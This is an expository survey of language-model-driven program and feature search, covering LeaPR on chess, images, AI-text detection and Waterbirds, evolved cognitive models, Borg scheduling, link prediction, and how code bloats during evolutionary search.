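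### Are the features too simple?

In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) had language models propose 20 features at a time and found that the models usually chose the same few. Volkova and colleagues summarise the result as a preference for simple arithmetic on two columns.

Simple features can be useful, as the loan-to-income ratio shows. Features that give the predictor no new information are a more serious problem. For example, the logarithm of income is useless to a decision tree because it leaves the applicants in the same order. When Volkova and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write ordinary Python, 30% of the columns in the selected programs were redundant in this way. With TabDAG's graph edits, the share was 11%.

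They also had TabDAG's columns labelled without revealing which system had produced them. Of these columns, 85% were labelled as specific to the table's subject, compared with 5% for OpenFE, and 36% were labelled as built in several steps. So a language model can write more elaborate features when the system encourages it to. It is less clear whether this affects accuracy, because Volkova and colleagues found that boosted trees could reconstruct almost every new column from the raw ones, whichever method had produced it.

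### Does the model remember the data?

The other objection is that language models may have memorised the public tables in these tests. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave a model the first rows of the census table, cut off partway through the word "cleaners". The model completed the word and the row, then continued with the rows that follow in the table.

Memorised rows matter less when a language model writes feature code than when it makes the predictions itself, because a short feature function can't store the answers for thousands of test rows. A bigger worry is that the model was trained on public notebooks about the same table and reproduces the features that worked there. Those features would be useful on the test data, but the model might not produce equally good ones for a company's private records.

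Hollmann and colleagues included four tables released after GPT-4's training data ended. CAAFE improved the mean AUC on each of the four, by 0.004 on average. Its gain on the older tables was about the same, excluding tic-tac-toe and the balance scale. There is therefore no sign that memorization helped, but the gains are too small to settle the question.

Nam and colleagues tested OCTree on 19 other tables with the column names hidden and the numbers rescaled. OCTree still cut XGBoost's average error from 16.5% to 15.7%.

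In the newest test, Volkova and colleagues reran TabDAG on five tables with the real column descriptions, neutral ones, or descriptions swapped between columns. On the aircraft-wing data, R² was 0.948 with the raw columns, 0.966 with features written from neutral descriptions and 0.975 with features written from the real ones. The order was the same on the particle physics table. Real descriptions gave better results than neutral ones for energy use, but worse results for classifying objects in the night sky, and there was no clear difference for gallstones. Each result comes from a single search.

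The search can therefore find useful features even when recognisable names are hidden, at least on some tables. But hiding the names keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as the physics of airflow, as well as any memory of the dataset, so the test can't separate their effects. Volkova and colleagues consider the memorisation question unresolved.

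## Code features for chess positions, images and text

Raw images and chessboards are hard for decision trees because a single pixel or square usually isn't meaningful by itself, unlike a table column such as income. Suppose a tree estimates White's chance of winning from the 64 squares. Each question can test only one square, such as whether a white knight stands on f3. A path with six questions covers at most six squares, so the tree gives the same answer whether or not Black has a queen on one of the other 58.

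Chess players usually begin with material balance, the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's:

```python
VALUES = {"pawn": 1, "knight": 3, "bishop": 3,
          "rook": 5, "queen": 9, "king": 0}

def material_balance(white, black):
    return sum(VALUES[p] for p in white) - sum(VALUES[p] for p in black)
```

A tree that asks only whether White is more than three points ahead already uses the whole board.

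The same problem comes up with DNA. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) trained CART to recognise sequences containing TATA. Deep trees could memorise the training sequences position by position but did poorly on new ones. A feature function can find TATA anywhere in a sequence with the single test `"TATA" in sequence`.

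In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write hundreds of such functions, then trained a random forest on their outputs. They call the result a LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representation) model. It runs without a neural network. They tested two ways of finding the features, called F2 and D-ID3.

### F2: scoring all the features together

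FunSearch can score each candidate separately because each one is a complete solution. But a feature is only part of a predictor, so its usefulness depends on the other features.

Scoring each new feature by how much it improves the predictor when it is added favours early features. Suppose the first feature counts White's pieces and cuts the error from 0.30 to 0.25, for a score of 0.05. Fifty features later, material balance cuts the error from 0.18 to 0.16 and scores only 0.02. Material balance is the better feature, but the piece count keeps the higher score because it was added before any other feature had reduced the error. Every prompt would then show the language model the same early features as the best examples.

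F2, or Features FunSearch, rescores everything in each round:

1. F2 trains a random forest on all the features so far.
2. It gives each feature an importance score, based on how much the forest's questions about that feature help to separate the examples.
3. The language model sees the most important features and a random selection of the others, with their code and scores.
4. The model writes ten new features.
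5. F2 runs these on a sample of training examples and drops any that crash, take too long or return an invalid number.

The order of arrival no longer matters. In one published chess prompt, the most important of ten features compares how many squares each side's pieces attack (importance score 0.329), followed by material balance (0.199) and the difference in legal moves (0.165). Importance scores can understate good features, because two near-copies split the score and can both look mediocre.

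### D-ID3: a new feature where the tree fails

D-ID3 is based on ID3, an older algorithm similar to CART. ID3 chooses from a fixed list of features, while D-ID3 asks for new ones as it goes:

1. D-ID3 finds the leaf that accounts for the most training error.
2. The language model sees the questions that lead to that leaf and, where possible, some of the training examples there with their labels.
3. The model writes ten features to tell those examples apart.
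4. D-ID3 tries the new features, along with those proposed earlier for questions higher up the same path, and splits the leaf with the best one.

A feature for D-ID3 only has to be useful at one leaf, so features become more specialised as the tree grows. An early chess feature adds up piece values in six lines of code. A late one uses 51 lines to score pawns by how close they are to promotion, with extra weight for those that no enemy pawn can stop.

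Poesia and Sampaio discard the finished tree but keep the features it uses, and they train a new forest of 500 trees on them, as they do with F2's features. Both methods can produce up to 1,000 features, but D-ID3 makes 1,000 calls to the language model and F2 makes only 100. With GPT-5 mini, a D-ID3 run cost between $0.50 and $5, and an F2 run cost about a tenth as much. Runs took 5 to 24 hours on an ordinary computer, mostly calculating feature values.

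Slightly earlier, *Decision Tree Induction with Dynamic Feature Generation*, by Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, had presented the idea of inventing features for DNA during tree construction.

### Chess: level with a transformer, up to a point

The chess models learned to predict White's winning chances as estimated by Stockfish, the strongest publicly available chess program. The test used 1,000 held-out positions from online games. To choose a move, a model evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best. The last column shows how often its choice matched Stockfish's:

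| Predictor | Training positions | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | – | – | 11.4% |
| Forest, raw squares | 200,000 | 0.248 | 0.306 | 14.5% |
| F2, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.163 | 0.783 | 16.7% |
| F2, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.169 | 0.762 | 31.4% |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 0.806 | 17.2% |
| D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 0.789 | 33.5% |
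| Transformer | 50 million | 0.161 | 0.795 | 30.3% |
| Transformer, larger run | 500 million | – | – | 58.5% |

With the same number of training positions, LeaPR's features raise the forest's correlation with Stockfish from 0.306 to as much as 0.806, level with a 270-million-parameter transformer trained on 250 times as many positions. The comparison slightly favors LeaPR, because the language models had already learned about chess from their training data. LeaPR's lead in choosing moves, 33.5% to 30.3%, could also be chance, since there were only 1,000 test positions.

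The main reason for caution is the larger training run by Ruoss and colleagues, who designed the transformer. They trained it on 500 million positions, and it matched Stockfish's move 58.5% of the time. LeaPR can't reach that accuracy just by using more data, since Poesia and Sampaio saw almost no benefit from training their forests on more than 200,000 positions.

GPT-4o mini's features gave the most accurate estimates of winning chances but were hardly better than raw squares for choosing moves. Poesia and Sampaio don't explain this. The features may be too coarse. Most moves capture nothing, so a feature such as material balance has the same value after nearly every move and can't help choose between them.

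### Images: not much better than raw pixels

MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains similar images of clothes. Each has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.8 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| Forest, raw pixels | 95.6 | 88.3 |
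| D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 96.9 | 88.5 |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| F2, GPT-5 mini | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| F2, GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 80.3 |

The forest that used raw pixels beat three of the four LeaPR models on both collections. The fourth beat it by 1.3 points on digits and 0.2 on clothes. Raw pixels work better than raw chess squares because the images are small and the digits are centred, so a dark pixel in the middle helps to rule out a zero.

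D-ID3 was also limited by its prompts, which contained the labels of the images at a leaf but not the images themselves. For a leaf where most of the digits were 8s and 5s, GPT-5 mini had to rely on what it had learned in training about their shapes. It wrote a function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since a 5 has loose ends and an 8 has none. A model given the misclassified images might do considerably better.

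### Detecting AI-written text

The text task was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT and Claude, using the essays, stories and news articles in the Ghostbuster dataset. The Ghostbuster detector, which runs text through language models, had an F1 score of 99.0. RoBERTa, a neural network trained for the task, scored 98.1. The best LeaPR model, D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini, scored 98.8, and the other three LeaPR models scored between 97.7 and 98.6.

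This is LeaPR's best result against neural networks, but some of it may come from a shortcut. Poesia and Sampaio ranked the features by SHAP values, which split the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction into a contribution from each feature. One of the top three features was the share of quotation marks that are curly rather than straight. In human texts this share was usually zero or one, perhaps because a writer's software converts all the quotation marks or none. AI texts often mixed curly and straight marks.

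Another top feature was the share of the text inside parentheses. Nearly every text with more than 10% in parentheses was by a person.

Neither pattern has much to do with how people and language models write in general. Anyone could remove the first by pasting the text into an editor that straightens quotation marks. The reported scores come from tests on texts from the same sources as the training texts, so they don't show how well the detector would work elsewhere. A neural detector might rely on the same clue, but that would be harder to discover.

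### Birds and their backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset places some land birds and water birds on the wrong type of background to test whether a classifier relies on the background, a known shortcut. In the validation data, an F2 model with features from GPT-5 mini correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of land birds on a water background.

Poesia and Sampaio examined the first land bird that the model misclassified as a water bird. The three features with the highest SHAP values measured how colourful the centre of the image was, the image's ratio of blue to green, and how much of it was green. GPT-5 mini's descriptions of the last two mention vegetation. Other features were meant to describe the bird, for example by detecting warm colours, but the forest did not use them.

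The researchers already knew what to look for here, and the drop in accuracy alone would have revealed a problem. The readable features helped to identify the cause. They also suggest deleting the vegetation features and retraining the forest as a repair, though Poesia and Sampaio don't report trying it. The curly quotes are a more impressive discovery because nobody had planted them.

Such explanations depend on the descriptions attached to the code, and some published descriptions are wrong. One text feature is supposed to measure passive voice, but it counts any word after "is" or "was", including "happy" in "she is happy". Another is meant to count first-person pronouns but never finds "I", because it converts the text to lower case and then looks for a capital letter. A chess feature described as measuring attackers near each king is zero unless a king is in check. Someone who reads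 only the descriptions in a list of SHAP values would miss all three errors.

### Readable parts, unreadable whole

Each feature is usually short enough to check in a few minutes, but the complete model is not. One chess model contains up to 50,000 lines of feature code. The forest then combines the features with 500 trees, each up to 50 comparisons deep, so a single prediction can take up to 25,000 comparisons.

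*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) points out that the path through a single tree explains its prediction, but adding trees makes the model harder to interpret, so its predictions have to be explained after the fact. Poesia and Sampaio therefore rely on SHAP values. In the bird example, the top three values add up to only 0.116. If they are in units of predicted probability, as is common for forests, those three features together shifted the prediction by about 12 percentage points, and the list does not explain the rest of the prediction.

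A LeaPR model is readable only in the weakest sense, since a person can read any line of it but could not predict its output for a new chess position without running the code. It is still easier to investigate than a neural network, because the quantities it combines have names and a person can test each one separately.

### Smaller models

The DNA classifier of Huynh and colleagues, called DEFT, also creates features as it grows a tree, but it keeps a single tree at most six questions deep. At each question, GPT-4o proposes features with a biological reason for each, then revises them over 20 rounds. Accuracy in per cent was:

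| Task | CART | DEFT | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an enzyme pauses while copying DNA | 75.0 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Promoters, where copying starts | 79.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Enhancers, which increase copying | 67.4 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 70.4 |

The networks were better on all three tasks at ranking sequences by how likely they were to be positive, but DEFT comes close with a model that a biologist can follow by hand. On the first task, a tree only three questions deep was right 85.6% of the time. When Huynh and colleagues stopped asking for simple, intuitive features, that figure rose to 86.7%. Combining several DEFT trees also improved accuracy but made the model harder to read.

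Nobody has shown that one small tree could match LeaPR's forests on chess. Another option is to shrink a forest after training. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) groups similar trees and builds one artificial tree for each group. The smaller forest would probably need fewer of the 1,000 features, but it would only approximate the original.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses only ten features with logistic regression. A person can inspect the whole calculation, but the classifier is not a transparent program because its features are plain-language definitions that a language model has to apply to every new input.

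### Features built on other features

Another limitation of LeaPR, according to Poesia and Sampaio, is that every feature is computed from the raw input. In a neural network, later layers can build on earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. A LeaPR feature that depends on which pawns are passed has to compute this from the board, even if another feature already does. MICDE's *Learning Interpretable Models of Scientific Data* describes a University of Michigan project's plans to extend LeaPR to climate science, materials science and neuroscience, where layered features could be useful.

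TabDAG lets features for tables build on one another. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest equivalent for long texts, LLM-BlockFE, which was designed for credit-risk decisions. It builds five feature programs, each from up to five blocks of code. The language model adds one block at a time and can't change earlier blocks, so new code can use what the program has already calculated. LLM-BlockFE keeps a block only if it improves a predictor's validation score, and removes the program's latest block when further additions keep failing.

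On a set of remarks about borrowers, the text features raised AUC from 0.619 to 0.676. When the model could rewrite earlier blocks, AUC reached only 0.636. This supports building in small, fixed steps, although five blocks is shallow compared with most neural networks.

The finished programs run without a language model, and a lender uses them in five applications. One program counts filler words in customer calls. It found 32 in a call of 1,647 characters, a rate of 0.0194, and adjusted the feature by −0.0775 because the rate was below its threshold of 0.0629. An auditor can check every step. The output goes into XGBoost with the other features. Dai and colleagues use SHAP values to estimate how much the text features contribute.

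## How programs compare with neural networks in accuracy, data and cost

A comparison between a program and a neural network is fair if both learn from the same data, the network is tuned as carefully as the program search, and both are tested on the same held-out data. The chess comparison, for example, did not meet the first condition, because the transformer was trained on far more positions.

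Programs and networks both have a one-time cost, for the search or training run, and a cost for each prediction. If a program costs S dollars more to find than a network costs to train, and saves s dollars per prediction, it pays for itself after S / s predictions. For example, a program that costs $50 more to find and saves a hundredth of a cent per prediction pays for itself after 500,000 predictions. A large email provider would make that many very quickly, while a psychologist modelling 20 rats never would, but wants the program for other reasons.

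### Predicting the next choice

Models of behaviour offer the clearest comparison between programs and neural networks, because the networks are small enough to tune properly and scientists have spent years writing rival programs by hand. In the standard experiment, called a bandit task, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards change over time. The model has to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards.

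Most hand-written models keep a value for each option and move it towards every new reward:

- New value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate α of 0.2, a reward of 80 raises an option's value from 50 to 56. The model assigns higher probabilities to options with higher values. The neural network it is compared with is usually recurrent. It processes the choices and rewards one at a time and carries forward an internal state whose meaning nobody specifies in advance.

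The usual score is normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices the subject really made:

- Normalised likelihood = exp((1 / T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability the model gives to choice t. A model that gives 0.8 to one choice and 0.2 to the next scores 0.4. Random guessing among four options scores 0.25.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write programs that model the behavior of people, rats and fruit flies. The evolved programs beat the best hand-written model for each species.

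It is less clear whether the programs also matched neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the work that covered only rats, in which a simple network did significantly better than the programs. Wang and colleagues write that the later programs fit as well as networks. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* that no earlier search of this type had matched networks. Their team overlaps heavily with the original one, so they should know the earlier results well, but their claim also makes their own result look newer.

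Their system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve. It evolves programs on half of the subjects and tests them on the other half. For most datasets, an ordinary optimiser fits each program's adjustable numbers to some of a subject's sessions, and the score comes from that subject's remaining sessions. The table shows differences in normalised likelihood, in percentage points, for programs selected only for accuracy:

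| Task | Program against hand-written model | Program against network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

In the two-step task, a choice leads by chance to one of two outcomes, and the reward depends on the outcome. Averaged over the five datasets, programs and networks differed by only 0.05 points.

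Kasenberg and colleagues tuned the networks carefully, trying three learning rates, eight sizes from 1 to 128 units and three random starts, and choosing the best stopping point. But for monkeys and rats, each network learned from only one animal's sessions, while data from every animal in the training half helped shape the program's code. The monkey networks did worse than even the hand-written model, probably because they had so little data. A single network trained on all the monkeys might have done better.

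On the human data, a single network for everyone outperformed the programs, even though the optimiser fitted each program to each person. The network performed best at step 99,800 of 100,000, so longer training might have widened its lead.

The program search was also far larger than the network tuning. For each dataset, DataDIVER used three AlphaEvolve runs of 100,000 steps each to find accurate programs, before trying to simplify them. Tuning the networks involved comparing 72 combinations of settings and random starts.

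### Accurate programs and readable ones

The programs that match the networks are hard to read. Their Halstead effort averages 12.7 times that of the hand-written models, and Kasenberg and colleagues call them repetitive and overwhelmingly long. A second stage of the search produces shorter versions, the shortest with about a tenth of the effort, but these only have to keep half of the accuracy gained over the hand-written model. On the human data, they could lose about 2.9 of the 5.8 points gained, which would increase the network's lead from 0.9 points to nearly 4.

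The shorter programs still beat the hand-written models in nearly every case, and some contain ideas that nobody had tested. In the rule distilled from the human programs, the latest reward completely replaces the old value of the chosen option, as if α were 1, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. As a result, a good reward on the last turn makes a person more likely to repeat the choice, but good rewards from earlier turns make a switch more likely, because they have raised the value of the alternatives.

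Kasenberg and colleagues checked the recorded choices and found this pattern for rewards two to ten turns earlier. The standard model predicts the opposite. The network predicts people's choices more accurately than the program, but nobody could have found this rule by inspecting the network's weights.

For simple tasks, very small neural networks may offer some of the same insight as programs. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks of one to four units often beat classical models of learning and match larger networks. The state of a one-unit network is a single number, so a researcher can plot how each reward changes it.

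### Rock-paper-scissors

The rock-paper-scissors experiment studied language models as well as people. Wang and colleagues used 129,087 choices by 411 people, who played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. They then collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models playing the same bots. The neural baseline was again a recurrent network, and they searched extensively for good settings for it. For every method, they reported the best of three attempts.

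AlphaEvolve's programs predicted the behaviour of people and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, about as well as the network did. They predicted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 better than the network. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, while repeated checks on separate games kept the programs general. The programs also predicted behaviour better than an established type of model from behavioural game theory on all five datasets.

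Many programs had nearly the same accuracy but very different lengths, so Wang and colleagues needed a rule for choosing one to study. They started with the programs that no other program beat on both accuracy and Halstead effort. From these, they kept the ones whose normalised likelihood was within 0.005 of the best program's and picked the one with the lowest effort. If the best program scored 0.500, for example, they would consider only programs that scored at least 0.495.

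The chosen programs differ mainly in how they track the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The two Gemini programs count how often one move follows another, and the GPT 5.1 program takes the opponent's last two moves into account. These three models also beat the bots more often than people did, which is consistent with tracking opponents in more detail. However, a program's good fit to the data doesn't prove that a model or a person works the same way.

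### Two studies of reasoning and memory

Two other papers from 2026 extend the method beyond reward learning. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, present DisCo, an evolutionary search that tests only 200 candidates per run with an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), combines fit with a penalty for adjustable numbers:

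- BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability that the model gives to all the choices together. Lower is better. These are averages for participants whom the search never saw:

| Task | Participants in total | Best hand-written model | DisCo, blank start | DisCo, hand-written start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
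| Learning | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognising words | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Starting the search from an existing theory helped with planning but hurt on the other two tasks, perhaps because the search stayed too close to that theory. The hand-written models were fairly basic, and Kwon and colleagues used simplified versions for planning, so these gains don't show that DisCo would match a tuned network.

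A program that receives the whole record of a game could score well by using later events to "predict" an earlier choice. To detect this, DisCo also scrambles the later part of the record and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. A standard recurrent network can't use later events this way because it reads the record in order.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, study wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They give a language model a correct program and one person's wrong answer, and ask it for small edits that would make the program produce exactly that answer. They run each edited program and keep those that do.

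Given 15 attempts per answer, a language model wrote programs that reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong answers on one set of puzzles. Trying every possible one-line edit, more than 16 million in all, reproduced 25.8%. The programs that reproduced wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs, while programs made the same way from correct answers were only 5% shorter. This suggests that people often settle for a simpler rule. The 52.5% isn't comparable to a network's accuracy on held-out data, because the language model sees the answer it has to reproduce.

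### Scheduling in Google's data centres

The best-known practical case is the rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so if a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors.

Novikov and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that scores every machine when a job arrives, and tested candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is:

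- Score = −(c + m + c / m + m / c)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free capacity. The last two add up to 2 when the shares c and m are equal, and to more as they move apart, so they favour machines whose free capacity has the same proportions as the job.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 16 processors and 16 GB free, so c is 0.125, m is 0.5 and the score is −4.875. The rule chooses A, although B has more free processors and the same amount of free memory. On B, the job would have left 14 processors free but only 8 GB of memory.

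According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulations. They chose it over a deep reinforcement learning system, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. These are the developer's own claims, and they published no figures for the rejected network. The claim about debugging, at least, is easy to believe, because an engineer can use the formula to work out by hand why a job went to machine A.

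### Routes and schedules

Neural solvers are networks that learn to build routes or schedules directly. Liu and colleagues compared some of them with EoH on route planning. EoH had evolved a rule for guiding a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a finished route. The resulting routes were closer to the best known ones than the neural solvers' routes were. Much of this advantage comes from the local search, which also does very well with hand-written rules.

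Evolved rules look weaker when they build a route one stop at a time. SimpleEvol's average gap was 4.8% on routes with 50 stops, while good neural solvers typically get within 1% at that length.

Programs and neural networks can also be combined. Networks trained on short routes tend to do badly on long ones. Ye and colleagues used ReEvo to write a short function that adjusts a trained network's scores according to the distances between stops, which improved the network's results on longer routes. But the combination loses the main advantage of a transparent program, because the decisions still come from the network.

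### Predicting missing links

Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, used evolved code to predict which connections are missing from a graph, such as friendships between people or interactions between proteins. They hid up to a fifth of the links and used AUC to measure how well each method ranked the hidden links above truly unconnected pairs.

Their search, AntEvolve, scored candidates on only ten graphs. They ran it once with Gemini models and once with Qwen models, and compared the best program from each run with four existing methods:

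| Method | 550 small and medium graphs | 30 graphs, some much larger |
|---|---|---|
| Adamic–Adar (a formula based on shared neighbours) | 0.641 | 0.695 |
| Node2Vec (learned from random walks) | 0.635 | 0.768 |
| Stochastic block model (groups of similar nodes) | 0.765 | 0.851 |
| Stacked model (42 hand-picked features) | 0.778 | 0.869 |
| AntEvolve with Qwen | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| AntEvolve with Gemini | 0.913 | 0.951 |

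These are large gains over the human-designed methods, but they provide little evidence of how the programs compare with neural networks. The only neural method in the table is Node2Vec, which trains a shallow network and does worse than the simple formula on the smaller graphs. Vlaskin and Altmann list graph neural networks among the field's main approaches but did not test any.

The winning program isn't very transparent either. It calculates 24 features for each pair of nodes and trains many randomised decision trees on them. A person can read the features, as with LeaPR, but can't follow how the trees combine them.

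### When each approach does better

Programs tend to do well when there are few examples and the language model already knows the useful concepts. For example, textbooks describe learning rates, habits and forgetting, so the model can write them into a program, and the data are needed only to choose which ones to use and how strongly to weight them. A neural network has to learn everything from the examples. This works better when there are many examples and the input is an image, because nobody knows how to write down all the shapes that distinguish a shirt from a coat.

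The monkey data fit this explanation, and so do the image results for LeaPR. Several other results don't fit so neatly:

- **People choosing between four keys.** Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades, so the useful concepts should have been available. The network still won.
- **Rock-paper-scissors.** All four language models supplied 90,000 choices, yet the programs led on three datasets and tied on the fourth. The amount of data can't explain that difference.
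- **Small tables.** TabPFN-3 usually did better on the raw columns than boosted trees did with features written by a language model, even when there were few rows.
- **Parity.** Even 100,000 examples did not help a small network learn a rule that a short program expresses exactly.

TabPFN-3 suggests that networks trained from scratch are at a disadvantage on small datasets because they start with no relevant knowledge, a problem pretrained networks don't have. Most of the wins for programs in behavioural modelling came against networks trained from scratch, and a network pretrained on many behavioural experiments would be harder to beat. However, pretraining might not help with parity.

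### Running costs, changed inputs and repairs

Programs run much faster than large neural networks, but this advantage mostly disappears against small ones. Kovács and colleagues' rules took less than a thousandth of the time that a language model needed for the same passage. However, the network that best predicted people's choices had 16 units and roughly 1,100 weights, so any laptop can run it almost instantly.

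Evolved code can also be slow. The best Qwen program for link prediction calculates how often each node lies on the shortest path between two others, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of links. For a graph with a million of each, that is roughly a trillion steps. The Gemini program avoids such features and runs much faster than both the Qwen program and the stacked model, so it can handle graphs with millions of links. The search that produced it cost $52.50, compared with $9.60 for the Qwen search.

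There is less evidence about how programs and networks perform on changed inputs. Wang and colleagues multiplied all the rewards in rock-paper-scissors by ten and tested the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the new games. Its normalised likelihood fell from 0.491 to 0.462. Random guessing scores 0.333, so the program lost about a fifth of its lead over guessing. The researchers did not report the same test for the recurrent network. The evolved packing rules did badly on unfamiliar item sizes, so code isn't automatically more robust than a network.

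The link-prediction study shows more clearly how readable features help with repairs. Vlaskin and Altmann examined the best Qwen program and found that one feature was the difference between two nodes' ID numbers. These numbers should be arbitrary labels, but in many datasets nodes with nearby numbers are related. When they shuffled the IDs, the Qwen program's accuracy dropped significantly, while the Gemini program's stayed the same.

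Testing on new graphs had not exposed the problem, because the IDs in those graphs were informative too. A neural network could learn the same shortcut if its input included the IDs. Shuffling the IDs would reveal the shortcut in the network too, but someone would have to think of running that test. In the Qwen program, the shortcut was feature 38 of 40, and an engineer could delete it and retrain the classifier on the other 39.

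## Why program code grows during search and how it is kept short

Evolved programs are often longer than necessary. FunSearch's packing rule c12, for example, has eleven branches, but removing five of them doesn't change its choices. Bloat, or growth in size without a matching gain in fitness, was a familiar problem in genetic programming decades before language models wrote code.

### Bloat with random crossover

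*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reports searches run for thousands of generations to see how far programs would grow. The task has six true-or-false inputs, and the program should return one of four of them, as selected by the other two. Programs combine the inputs with AND, OR, NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither"), and fitness is the number of correct answers on the 64 possible input combinations. Every new program comes from crossover of random branches, with no mutation.

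In a typical run, one program at generation 400 had a perfect score and 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected the output. A hundred generations later, a typical program had 16,831 instructions, including 141 effective ones, and the working part looked much the same.

This example shows how so much code can do nothing:

```text
(A AND B) OR (big AND (C AND NOT C))
```

`C AND NOT C` is always false, so `big AND (C AND NOT C)` is too. The whole expression is equivalent to `A AND B`, even if `big` is ten thousand instructions long.

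Useless code spreads because it protects the working code from crossover. The program with 15,495 instructions has only 111 working ones, so a random cut lands in the working code 0.7% of the time. If it had only 111 useless instructions, a cut would land there half the time. Crossover usually damages working code, so a program with more useless code has more children that work as well as it does. In one typical run, once the whole population had reached a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers over the next 500 generations changed only code beneath an instruction whose output never varied.

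Selection also removes small programs. In 90% of the cases where a child of two perfect parents scored worse than they did, the parent that supplied most of its code was smaller than average. Such children tend to be small, so discarding them raises the average program size. Fitness counts only correct answers, so useless instructions don't lower a program's score.

Langdon suggests that growth has a limit. Once programs are so large that crossover rarely hits the working part, all programs have the same fitness and the average size drifts up and down at random. He puts the balance point at roughly the population size times the size of the working part, or 500 × 497 = 248,500 instructions in one run. For populations of 50, he expected about 25,000. The median over ten very long runs was 42,507 and the largest programs had millions of instructions, so even if the limit is real, programs near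 it are far too long for anyone to read.

### What changes when a language model makes the edits

A language model reads the program and chooses what to change, so thousands of dead lines no longer protect the working lines from changes in the same way. This removes the main cause of the bloat Langdon described.

If the evaluator returns only accuracy, useless code does not lower a program's score. Adding code is probably safer than removing it, because deleting a line can easily break a program, while an extra condition that applies to few inputs usually leaves the score about the same. A search that keeps any program that scores at least as well as before will then accept more additions than deletions.

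Language models also bring a cause of their own. *LLM-Meta-SR* calls it "complexity bias": during a search, models tend to write overly long or intricate code, and redundant logic builds up. One form this can take is a new special case for each mistake. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), which describes a search for error-correcting codes, the model's typical edits include adding new strategy branches. A spam filter might grow like this:

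```python
def is_spam(message):
    text = message.lower()
    if "free" in text and "http" in text:
        return True
    if "free" in text and "www." in text:        # added in round 12
        return True
    if "prize" in text and text.count("!") > 4:  # added in round 20
        return True
    return text.count("!") > 3                   # was > 6 until round 31
```

The branch from round 20 was useful while the last line required more than six exclamation marks. Since round 31 it has had no effect, because the last line now catches every message with more than four. Deleting the branch would not improve the program's score.

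Models often add back code that was deleted earlier in the search. In the 121 searches covered by *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. This share rose during the search in 118 of the 121 cases.

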